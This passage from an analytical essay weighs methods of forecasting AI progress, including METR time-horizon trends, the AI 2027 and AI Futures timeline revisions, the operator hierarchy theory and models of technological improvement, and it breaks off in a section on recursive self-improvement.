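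Much of this gap may arise because the two organisations time different people. METR times people who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it, and AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours takes an experienced employee between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours, which is close to OpenAI's figures. The ratio comes from a small set of problems, so the agreement could be luck. If the ratio holds, an AI system needs 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings to do an experienced employee's month of work than to do a newcomer's, which would add seven months to more than two years.

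OpenAI's figures also show fast growth. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Naam used an 80% success rate and found much slower growth than the forecasts implied, but he compared only June to October, and four months is a short period for estimating a trend.

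Tasks that require judgement are a more serious difficulty. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for the November update, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so the curve for checkable tasks may rise for years while progress on other work follows a different one.

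### Testing a constant chance of failure

METR's formula describes how success falls with length without explaining it. The philosopher Toby Ord offered an explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that a long task is a chain of steps, that any failed step ruins the whole, and that the chance of failure is the same in every minute of human working time. Success then falls in the same way as radioactivity:

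*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is a small structural account, because it derives the curve from how a task is organised. It is also easy to test, because it requires every model's 80% horizon to be log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 times its 50% horizon, whereas METR's formula allows any ratio.

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, which is 0.09 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 on the enlarged suite, the 80% horizon was about 0.10 times the 50% horizon.

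Some of the difference comes from METR's method. Noise in the task lengths and occasional failures on very easy tasks both lower the 80% horizon. With those failures replaced by successes, the ratio for Opus 4.6 rises to about a quarter, which is still lower than Ord's formula predicts. METR also fitted a Weibull curve, which extends Ord's formula by letting the rate of failure rise or fall during a task. After a rough correction for noise, this curve gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 14 minutes. The ratio of 0.18 implies that failure becomes less likely per minute as a task goes on.

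Results on individual tasks are clearer evidence that the rate of failure per minute differs between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If the rate were the same for all tasks, GPT-5 should have succeeded in all of six attempts on at most one task in 15.

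However, each task could still have a constant failure rate of its own. Suppose that the chance of success halves with every 10 minutes of task length for half of the tasks, and with every 1,000 minutes for the rest. The average success rate then falls to 80% at 7 minutes and to 50% at 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.15, even though every task follows Ord's rule. The measured ratios therefore rule out a single failure rate for all tasks, but not the idea that long tasks fail because errors accumulate.

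The choice of formula matters when work must be reliable. With a constant failure rate, Opus 4.5 would have a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Extending METR's fitted curve gives seven seconds, although METR thinks its data are too sparse to measure horizons at that level. Neither formula predicts how fast *h* will grow, so the trend does not depend on which one is right.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project

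The best-known forecast based on METR's curve is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *AI 2027* reached this date partly by extending the time horizon until an AI could do all the programming at a leading AI company. It gave a large share of the probability to an accelerating trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

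If the first doubling takes *T*, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*T*

If the first doubling takes 131 days, METR's middle rate, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days, wherever it starts. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the blogger titotal objected that the starting horizon hardly affects the result, though it should be the most important measurement in the forecast. Getting from 12 hours to a working month takes 432 days. If the starting horizon were a million times shorter, about 43 thousandths of a second, it would take 1,202 days, only about two years longer. titotal also argued that the accelerating curve fitted the past data poorly.

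Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended its assumption that growth accelerates. He argued that an AI that did tasks of every length at least as well as people would have an infinite horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. The argument is valid, but it shows only that growth must accelerate at some point before such an AI exists, not that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

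In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would come after about three.

The AI Futures Project now uses a more detailed model. It defines an automated coder as an AI that the leading company would value more than all its human programmers. The modellers choose the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model uses it to estimate how much effective compute that coder requires and when a developer will have that much. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate.

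They prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Since an uplift of 1 means no benefit, they assume the excess over 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1.5 becomes 2 after the excess doubles once, 3 after it doubles twice and 5 after it doubles three times. Uplift is closer to the outcome they want to forecast, but the data rely on programmers' own judgement of how much faster AI makes them.

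In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

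The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report estimated that test scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, and the forecasters used this to derive a research speed-up of 1.7. According to Lifland and colleagues, that put progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas the grading a few months earlier had put it well behind. The two comparisons use different quantities, since the later one is based on the speed-up of research and the earlier one on a range of measurable predictions.

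Their most aggressive forecast in August had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3, and by the same reasoning AI would then account for a speed-up of about 1.24. Moving a forecast by a year or more because of one uncertain number repeats a weakness of Cotra's model, whose date depended heavily on a single estimate of algorithmic progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks forecasters were right to move their dates forward but should have made much of the change months earlier. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

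### The expert panel

Larger panels expect much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked experts and superforecasters when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It defined this as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median arrival date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

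Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Their definition is, if anything, more demanding, since it requires AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks. Definitions therefore don't explain the difference of about 20 years. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, but that report moved the AI Futures dates by a year or two, so it can explain only a small part of the difference.

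METR's windows cannot explain the gap either, because even the one with the slowest growth reaches tasks of a working month at 80% success in 2029. A panellist who expects 2050 must believe that growth in the horizon will slow greatly, or that a system that can do a month of checkable programming will still be decades away from doing everyone's job.

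## The operator hierarchy: a forecast from structure

In the second and third chapters of his thesis, Jagers op Akkerhuis looks for a rule that leads from each of nature's building blocks to the next, and uses it to describe what comes after animals with brains. His forecast starts from what a thinking machine has to contain, which a forecaster doesn't need to know to extend a curve of computer speed, training compute or task length.

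The idea came from research on pollution. In 1992 he had to combine the results of about two dozen doctoral projects on poisons in soil, and he wanted an ordered list of everything in an ecosystem that a poison could damage. The usual list runs from atoms through molecules, organelles, cells, organs and organisms to populations. He found it inconsistent because bacteria are organisms without organs, and organelles, the working parts inside a cell, could not have evolved before cells.

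### Closure, hypercycle and interface

Jagers op Akkerhuis requires a hierarchy in which no level can be skipped. The sequence "sand, stones, planet" breaks this rule, because sand can form a planet without forming stones first. He calls the building blocks that satisfy the rule "operators" and defines them with three further terms.

A closure is a set of interactions that forms a complete circle. A hypercycle, a term he takes from the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster, is a cycle made of cycles. An enzyme works in a cycle because it binds to a molecule, changes it and returns to its original form. If one enzyme makes a second, and the second makes the first, their cycles form a hypercycle that can reproduce itself. An interface, such as a cell's membrane, is a boundary through which the hypercycle interacts with its surroundings.

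An operator is a hypercycle with an interface, or several such units joined together. Stars, ecosystems and societies consist of operators but are not operators themselves.

Four major steps lead from particles to brains:

1. Quarks exchange gluons, the particles that carry the force between them. This binds them into hadrons, such as protons and neutrons.
2. Protons and neutrons exchange pions, which are small particles made of two quarks, and so form a nucleus. Below about 3,000 kelvin, electrons settle around the nucleus as an interface, which completes the atom.
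3. Atoms join into molecules, some of which act as enzymes. When a set of enzymes make one another and a membrane encloses them, the result is a cell.
4. Cells join into many-celled organisms, in which some nerve cells form small looped groups. When these groups link up in a larger loop, they form a hypercycle, with sense organs and muscles as its interface. Jagers op Akkerhuis calls an organism or machine with such a network a "memon".

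Hadrons have no interface, so he has to make an exception for them at the start. The last step has the least evidence. He models the looped groups on small artificial networks from 1989 and identifies them with minicolumns, narrow columns of nerve cells in the cortex of mammals. But he also counts most other animals as memons, and we can learn little about their brains from minicolumns. He admits that the proof for this step is "still rather thin".

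The word "hypercycle" also covers very different things. Quarks that exchange gluons and enzymes that make each other can be drawn with similar diagrams, but their forces have almost nothing in common. Jagers op Akkerhuis notes that even a real enzyme hypercycle looks like a tangled web in which nobody can pick out the central cycle. This makes it hard to decide whether a given brain or machine contains a hypercycle.

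### How repeated properties fill the table

Each major step introduces a property that later operators can gain again through a smaller change. Hadrons introduced the joining of similar units, atoms the interface, and cells the copying of their own structure. Memons introduced what he calls auto-evolution, in which a network continuously changes through its own activity.

Atoms can therefore add joining, which gives molecules. Cells can add joining, a second interface around their genetic material, or both. Memons can add joining, a second interface and copying. Jagers op Akkerhuis numbers the types in binary, with one digit for each property.

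| Added properties | Atoms | Cells | Memons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10: atom | 100: bacterium | 1000: animal with a brain |
| Joining | 11: molecule | 101: blue-green algae | 1001: predicted |
| Interface | | 110: cell with a nucleus | 1010: uncertain |
| Interface and joining | | 111: plants and fungi | 1011: uncertain |
| Copying | | | 1100: predicted |
| Copying and joining | | | 1101: predicted |
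| Copying and interface | | | 1110: predicted |
| All three | | | 1111: predicted |

If memons can gain the three properties independently, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types. If a memon must be able to copy itself before it can gain the second interface, types 1010 and 1011 are impossible and six remain. The earlier operators don't show which rule is right, because cells can gain only two properties and both rules then give four types. One type of memon, animals with brains, already exists, so either seven or five are still to come.

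He compares the scheme to Mendeleev's periodic table, whose gaps pointed to undiscovered elements. But Mendeleev knew dozens of elements, whereas this table extends a pattern found in eight known types, counting the hadron. The known groups contain one, two and four types. The next group would have eight if the number doubles and six if it rises by two, so even the number of gaps depends on the rule chosen.

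### The predicted memons

The prediction he considers safest is that memons will some day join into larger units, as atoms and cells did. He warns against picturing these units as linked human brains, because individual memons may first become much more complex. Such a picture would be like explaining an animal as a clump of bacteria.

The most important prediction is of a memon that can read and copy its own network. A brain would need extra sensory cells to trace every connection and measure the strength of every synapse, and he thinks it almost impossible for evolution or genetic engineering to produce this. A computer that simulates a network already has to store this information. He concludes that memons of this type will be machines, and that people will have to build the first ones because a machine cannot descend from cells.

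Such a machine could pass on everything it knows very quickly, whereas people pass on genes and then need years to educate their children. It could also make slightly altered copies of parts of its network, compare them and keep the best, or trade parts with other machines. Competition for energy and computing space would eventually lead these machines to cooperate and connect physically.

He admits that the second interface is harder to picture. In a cell with a nucleus, a membrane separates the stored genetic code from the enzymes outside it. By analogy, a memon might keep most of its knowledge in a coded library and unpack only what it needs. He suggests that the library could use crystals that lasers write and read. The memon might also have a layer that translates between its network and a new body.

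### Copying in current AI systems

Developers can copy a trained neural network exactly, as Jagers op Akkerhuis predicted. But Moravec had already pointed out in 1998, without using a hierarchy of particles and cells, that one robot's learning could be copied to another. A network can be copied if it runs as software, so anyone could copy simulated networks long before 2001, including the small looped ones that Jagers op Akkerhuis cites as models.

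The prediction has also only partly come true. He describes a memon that examines its own connections and decides what to change. A language model does not normally read its own parameters, and its developers make the copies.

His prediction of a coded library is too vague to count as a success. Current systems can look up stored documents on demand, which resembles such a library, but any computer with a disk can do the same. Groups of AI agents that exchange messages do not fulfil the prediction of joined memons either, because he requires a structural connection like the one between the cells of a body.

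The table also has no place for a unit that combines people and machines, because each entry assumes units of one type. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, discusses research that compares close cooperation between humans and AI with the origin of multicellular life and examines whether this cooperation could produce a new evolutionary individual. Such an individual would combine copyable networks with brains that cannot be copied.

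### Goals for builders

Jagers op Akkerhuis claims that his theory has four advantages over forecasts that extend trends. One is that it describes the structure of future systems and so gives engineers something to aim for. He thinks its most direct practical value is the suggestion that AI should use hypercyclic neural networks.

AI developers have since succeeded by going in nearly the opposite direction. They replaced the LSTM, whose running summary loops back into the network at every step, with the more efficient transformer, which has no such loop. The LSTM is closer to a hypercycle than the transformer is, though it isn't a full one.

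A structure that evolution favoured in animals may be a poor goal for engineers. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) points out that looped networks are more compact than equivalent networks without loops but harder to train. Compactness matters a great deal to animals because they have to feed every nerve cell, but a developer with a large budget may care more about easy training.

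### Whether a transformer refutes the theory

He also claims that his theory can be falsified. It would fail if someone found another operator between two of his steps, or an intelligence capable of auto-evolution without hypercyclic circuits. The transformer is the obvious candidate for such an intelligence.

When a transformer produces a token, information moves through its layers in one direction. The model then adds the token to its input and runs again, which creates a loop through the text. A hypercycle needs looped modules linked in a larger loop, and a single model writing text has only the one loop through its text. Two models that answer each other might qualify, since each loops through its own text and their conversation links the loops. But if that is enough, almost any two programs that communicate form a hypercycle.

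It is equally unclear whether a transformer is capable of auto-evolution. Erden (2025) argues in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* that a language model that adapts to examples in a prompt hasn't really learned, because its parameters stay the same. When developers do train a network on something new, it tends to lose what it learned earlier unless they mix in old examples. By Erden's standard, a language model in ordinary use does not develop itself. Jagers op Akkerhuis, however, describes auto-evolution as internal interactions that continuously change the state of the network's modules, and a transformer's internal state does change with every token.

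| | Only lasting changes to the network count as auto-evolution | Changes during a conversation also count |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding text back is not a hypercycle | The transformer is no test | The theory is false |
| Feeding text back is a hypercycle | The transformer is no test | The theory survives |

The theory is false on only one of these four readings, and his definitions are too loose to show which is right. It is falsifiable in principle, but a defender could reconcile it with the most successful AI systems so far by choosing a different definition. Someone defending a trend forecast can likewise avoid refutation by raising the threshold.

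The claim that intelligence requires loops also faces a mathematical problem. One can "unroll" a looped network by copying it once for each time step and connecting the copies in a row. The result has no loops but gives the same output for as many steps as there are copies. Unrolling a network with a million connections for 1,000 steps produces about a billion connections. Jagers op Akkerhuis cites an argument by Bart Happel, who experimented with such networks, that replacing the loops would take an endless number of layers. That is true of a network that runs forever, but every brain runs for a finite time. Loops are therefore not necessary in principle, though they may be in practice because the unrolled network is so large.

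*Evolution of brains and computers* (Solé and Seoane, 2022) notes that the brains of birds and mammals have evolved separately for 340 million years and differ greatly in structure, yet produce similar behaviour. It also describes artificial networks that recognise images in stages, from edges to whole objects, much as the visual system does. Both cases support the idea that there are only a few good ways to process information. But if different wiring can produce similar minds, we should doubt that one type of circuit is essential.

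### No rate and no date

The claim that the theory allows a more precise treatment of speed is the weakest of the four. The thesis contains no growth rate, measured series or date. Its only statement on timing is that intelligent neural networks "can be expected in the near future", which is hardly more precise than Warwick's "reasonably near future".

The past steps do not give a rate either. Atoms formed about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, cells roughly ten billion years later, and animals with brains about three billion years after that. The intervals get much longer and then shorter, so they show no trend to extend to the next step. The theory concerns the order of the steps, which is compatible with any interval between them.

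He believed nobody could predict the skills of a newly designed neural network, so engineers would have to simulate large numbers of random networks, select the best and use them as parents for the next generation. He called this need for trial and error the Achilles' heel of computer intelligence. The speed of progress would depend on how fast engineers could run the trials, and he thought they already had the necessary genetic codes for network designs, efficient selection and fast computers.

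To forecast a date from his theory, Jagers op Akkerhuis would need the number of trials and the time each one takes, both of which Hanson asked Moravec to specify in 1998. The time per trial depends on computer speed, so the forecast would rely on one of the trends that Jagers op Akkerhuis criticised others for extending.

He was largely right that skills are hard to predict, even now that scaling laws make a model's loss fairly predictable. He was wrong about the method, since developers mostly train networks by adjusting their parameters step by step to reduce errors rather than breeding random networks.

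This unpredictability also limits his own theory. If nobody can infer a network's skills from its structure, we cannot tell whether a machine is intelligent from the fact that it has a hypercycle and an interface. By his definition most animals have both, including many that are not very clever. The theory offers at best a necessary condition for a thinking machine, as computer speed was for Kurzweil.

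### The evolutionary context

The last advantage he claims for the hierarchy is that it places intelligent machines in a wider account of evolution. He argues that people should decide whether they want to live among technical memons, and that refusing to build them would block the main path of evolution on Earth. He doubts that anyone could stop the research. He also says that the sequence has a direction but no goal, so there is no reason why the next stage has to be reached. This context may help people think about the choice, but it gives no grounds for expecting one outcome over another.

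Machines also fit awkwardly into the hierarchy. Jagers op Akkerhuis rejected the sequence "sand, stones, planet" because a planet can exist without the stones. A technical memon is made of chips and wires and contains no cells, so it skips the cell in the same way. He could answer, correctly, that animals made of cells have to exist before anyone can build the machine, but that would change the rule from one about what a thing is made of to one about what must come first in history.

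This change weakens the extrapolation, because a pattern in how particles and cells organise themselves is weak evidence about what engineers will build. Molecules make up cells, and cells make up animals, but animals do not make up computers. Each new operator up to animals formed through the interactions of older ones, whereas engineers would assemble the predicted one on purpose.

### Reception and the restatement as O-theory

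Much of the published discussion comes from people close to the work. For his book *Evolution and Transitions in Complexity* (2016), Jagers op Akkerhuis invited scientists from several fields to write chapters commenting on his own. Two of them, Henk Barendregt and Nico van Straalen, had been on the committee that assessed his thesis, and van Straalen had co-written the first article on the theory. A 2017 review in *BioScience*, which has the same title as the book, describes the hierarchy as a ladder from quarks to neural networks and reports that Jagers op Akkerhuis considers its rungs "increasing perfection". That phrase recalls Aristotle's natural ladder, which ranked everything in nature by perfection. The thesis names Aristotle's ladder as an early attempt at the same task.

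Recent work on evolution provides a more independent standard. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a list of eight major transitions in the history of life, such as the origin of chromosomes and of many-celled organisms. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, says that all the items on any such list should meet one definition, and that the explanation should be specific enough to separate them from ordinary evolutionary changes.

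The operator hierarchy nearly meets the requirement of a single definition, but it makes an exception for hadrons. It is a poor explanation. A rule general enough to cover both quarks and brains cannot explain why quarks combined or brains spread when they did, because quarks combine through a physical force, whereas brains spread because they helped animals to survive and reproduce.

Saberi also argues that transitions in life and in cognition belong on separate lists. Single cells that become an animal turn into parts of a larger individual that reproduces as a whole, whereas the evolution of a better brain creates no new kind of individual. Jagers op Akkerhuis puts both changes in one hierarchy, and his forecast depends on this because he uses properties of atoms and cells to predict what brains and machines will gain next.

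Jagers op Akkerhuis (2025) presents a revised version, called O-theory, in *There Is No Common Basis for Integrating Analyses of Hierarchy in Nature*. It replaces the hypercycle with "dual closure", a closed process and a closed boundary that depend on each other. For example, a bacterium's metabolism makes the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism from leaking away. This definition is clearer, but the article works it out for only one operator, the bacterium.

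He explains the extrapolation with the series II, III, IIII. Anyone who knows that each step adds a bar can write down the next one, provided that nothing disturbs the process. He made up the rule in this example, but in nature he has to infer the rule from a few known types, and other rules may fit them as well.

In the article, Jagers op Akkerhuis rules out other levels because each step requires dual closure, which limits the hierarchy to the present ones. But he chose dual closure to get a consistent series that he could extend. The list therefore follows from his criterion, but he has not shown that the criterion governs what can exist. He concedes that an equally useful ranking could exist, and proposes comparing rankings by their consistency, simplicity, scope and fit with real systems. He does not include success at predicting new systems. He refers readers to the 2001 article and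 his latest book, *The Third Law of Evolution and The Future of Life* (2024), for the predictions themselves.

O-theory is more useful for classifying the transitions on existing lists. Jagers op Akkerhuis distinguishes new operators from changes inside an operator and from groupings of several operators. He classes three of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's eight transitions as new operators, two as internal changes and three as groupings. Saberi sorts them differently but also concludes that the list mixes different kinds of event.

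### Transitions in the architecture of brains

Barron and colleagues offer a structural account of cognition that is much better supported by evidence. They explain the evolution of cognition by changes in computational architecture, meaning a nervous system's basic operations, representations and memory, and how information flows through it. They identify five architectures.

| Architecture | Example | Flow of information | What it makes possible |
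|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra | Locally, from sensing to movement | Getting used to a repeated stimulus |
| Centralised | Flatworm | Mostly forwards, through a brain | Combining several senses |
| Recurrent | Insect | In loops between brain regions | Linking events separated in time |
| Laminated | Bird | Through parallel looped systems that interact | Predicting consequences over different timescales |
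| Reflective | Human | Along routes that the brain can represent and change | Language and flexible planning |

Part of the evidence comes from maps of neural connections. In the fruit fly's brain, information runs in loops between the regions that prepare and control movement. In the worm *C. elegans*, it flows mainly forwards from the senses to the muscles. The worm has some looped connections too, so the classification depends on a judgement about the overall pattern.

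The rest of the evidence comes from experiments on learning. Hydras can get used to a stimulus or become more sensitive to it. Worms can also generalise and use information from one sense to recall something learned through another. Insects can learn simple abstract relationships, which fits the idea that loops keep a signal active long enough to compare it with a later one. These results match the proposed order, but if experiments haven't found some kind of learning in a simple animal, that may only mean nobody has designed the right one.

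Unlike Jagers op Akkerhuis, Barron and colleagues propose a specific cause for the transitions, namely the large amount of energy that brains use. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy, so natural selection should favour any wiring that does the same job with less energy. Loops let an animal reuse the same cells several times instead of growing more layers. At first the animal may gain no new ability, but its descendants can evolve abilities that the old wiring could not support. The explanation therefore doesn't depend on benefits that arrived millions of years after the change.

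However, brains do not fossilise, and Barron and colleagues claim only to show how the transitions could have happened. Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021), in *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition*, argue that new kinds of learning came first. As Saberi explains their account, selection favoured animals that learned better, and nervous systems changed to support the new kind of learning. Both accounts imply that wiring and learning go together, so the maps and experiments that show this cannot settle which came first.

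The evidence from worms also complicates the operator hierarchy. Jagers op Akkerhuis counts an animal as a memon if at least part of its brain has hypercyclic activity, so the worm's few loops might be enough to include it. But if most of the worm's behaviour comes from forward flow, the hypercycle may explain little of what its brain can do.

Barron and colleagues describe five architectures, each dependent on earlier ones, but they do not rank the later ones as better. Simpler nervous systems suit many animals better and survive damage that would cripple a more complex one. Computers need not follow the same order. An ordinary computer can already change its own program, which is a form of the reflection that appears last on the list, although programmers seldom use this ability.

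The operator hierarchy's central idea may still help with AI, because a change of architecture can matter more for what it later makes possible than for what a system can do immediately. The transformer may be a parallel, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. But the account gives no way to recognise such a change in advance or estimate when the next one will come.

The press release for the article, Science in Public's *Five steps to a world of intelligent life* (2023), suggests that AI has a long way to go before it can join the list. The article does not measure that distance. In animals, the transitions depended on mutation and on the energy nerve cells use, over hundreds of millions of years, and neither factor determines how quickly engineers can try out a new design.

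## Models that derive the pace of progress from its causes

The operator hierarchy gives the order of steps but not their timing. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had already explained in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) how levels of organisation can affect speed.

### Simon's watchmakers

Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first joins ten parts into a piece that holds together. Ten of these make a larger piece, and ten larger pieces make a watch. He completes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies for each watch, and when the phone rings he loses only the one he is working on.

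Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora finishes an assembly of ten with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The average number of parts a watchmaker must add before he gets *n* in a row is

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01

For ten parts this is 10.6, so Hora needs about 1,170 for his 111 assemblies, while Tempus needs 2.3 million. At one part a minute, Hora finishes a watch in 20 hours and Tempus in more than 18 years of full-time work.

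Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora. Simon got about 4,000 from a quicker calculation, which counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts reach the full ten. He warned readers not to take the number seriously, and it is very sensitive to the chance of a call. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, Tempus takes only 1.5 times as long as Hora.

Simon argued that the time a complex system takes to evolve depends on whether there are stable intermediate forms. If each level joins about the same number of parts and faces the same risk of falling apart, each should take about as long to form as the last. The steps of the operator hierarchy took very unequal times, so those conditions did not hold. For machine intelligence, nobody knows how many parts each level joins or how likely it is to fall apart.

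The arithmetic does apply to AI systems that work through long tasks. In Ord's model of their success rates, any failed step ruins the whole task, just as any interruption ruins Tempus's unfinished watch. A system that could check its work every ten steps and save what was right would work like Hora, and could finish much longer tasks without becoming more reliable at any single step. But an AI system may not notice its own mistake, whereas Hora always knows when he has been interrupted.

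### Connected parts slow improvement

Simon's model concerns how long it takes to build something once. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model how fast a technology gets cheaper as people keep redesigning it. The technology has *n* components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also changes the costs of the others that depend on it, so each change affects *d* components, including the one the designer chose. An attempt at improvement has three steps:

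1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for the components that depend on it.
3. Keep the changes if these components now cost less in total, and otherwise go back to the old design.

If *d* is 1 and new costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a component that costs 0.1 has a 10% chance of improving at each attempt. At a cost of 0.01 the chance is 1%, so progress slows as the design gets better. With more connections it slows much faster, because several random costs have to add up to a low total at once. After *t* attempts, the cost is roughly proportional to

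*t*^(−1/(*γd*))

where *γ* measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component. The table takes *γ* as 1.

| Components affected by each change (*d*) | Cost after doubling the number of attempts | Attempts needed to cut cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 71% | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 84% | 10,000 times as many |

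The number of components does not appear in the exponent. A large design takes longer to start improving, but in the long run a technology with 1,000 loosely connected components improves at the same rate as one with ten. In this model, the pace depends on how the components are connected, which none of the series for programme complexity measured.

In a real design, some components have more connections than others, and the hardest one to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost. With only one such bottleneck, cost stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly. With several, their improvements average out and cost falls more smoothly. The same process could therefore produce a steady cost curve in one technology and a jagged one in another.

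McNerney and colleagues offer little direct evidence. They fit power laws to the costs of coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors, and confirm their formula in simulations. They suggest comparing engineers' charts of real designs with cost records, but do not make the comparison. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) reports what it describes as the first empirical test. Detailed charts exist for very few technologies, so Basnet and Magee counted six words, including "prevent", "failure" and "undesirable", in about 100 leading patents for each of 27 technologies. Inventors tend to use these words when one part of a design interferes with another.

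Technologies whose patents contained fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so this measure accounts for a little under a third of the variation. In random groups of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. This is moderate support for the model, because the measure is so indirect. Inventors in a slow field may also write more about problems because they have gone unsolved for longer.

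Basnet and Magee also cite the engineer Daniel Whitney's physical explanation for the difference. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate one component from the next. Machines such as engines transmit a lot of power, which forces designers to match the parts to each other and causes side effects such as heat. If Whitney is right, progress under Moore's law was fast partly because circuits are unusually easy to divide into independent parts.

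Neither paper applies the model to AI. Doing so would require working out how many parts of a system are affected when developers change one. The improvements to language models that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved much less together than their separate savings implied, which hints that the parts are connected. The model also assumes that designers try changes at random within a fixed design, but AI researchers learn from earlier attempts and sometimes replace the whole architecture.

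Predicting a date would also require the number of attempts per year. METR has estimated something similar for one small task, a contest to train a language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contributors made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole speed-up took about 5,600 hours, or a little under three years of one person's working time. METR considers its estimate very uncertain. Because the estimate is an average, it also doesn't show whether later gains took longer than early ones, as the formula predicts.

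### The best defence of trend forecasting

Farmer and Lafond's method leaves out causes, but they tested it far more thoroughly than anyone has tested a causal model of AI progress. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Most were chemicals, and the rest included transistors, solar modules, televisions and beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, each using only the latest six years of data available at that date.

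Their model predicts how large the errors should be. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate each year. The second comes from error in the estimated rate of progress, whose effect on the forecast grows every year. The terms are equal when *τ* equals *m*, so when a forecast looks further ahead than the record goes back, error in the estimated rate matters more than future shocks. METR's record of time horizons, for example, goes back only to 2019.

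The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as the formula predicts. To match their size as well, Farmer and Lafond had to assume that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. Without this assumption, the predicted squared errors were about half the size of the real ones. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic, though there were fewer data for these forecasts.

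In their data, the price of transistors fell by about 39% a year over 38 years. Their formula gives a typical error of a factor of six in price for a forecast 20 years ahead, which is equivalent to 3.6 years of price decline. In about 95% of cases, the predicted date for a given price would be within roughly seven years of the true date.

Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies had improved, so they dropped nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out, so the results look somewhat better than a real forecaster could expect. The method also relies on future progress being produced in much the same way as past progress. Forecasters using it would get no warning if companies stopped hiring researchers, or if machines started to do the research.

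### Research effort and harder ideas

Economists try to model such changes by treating progress as something that research produces. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

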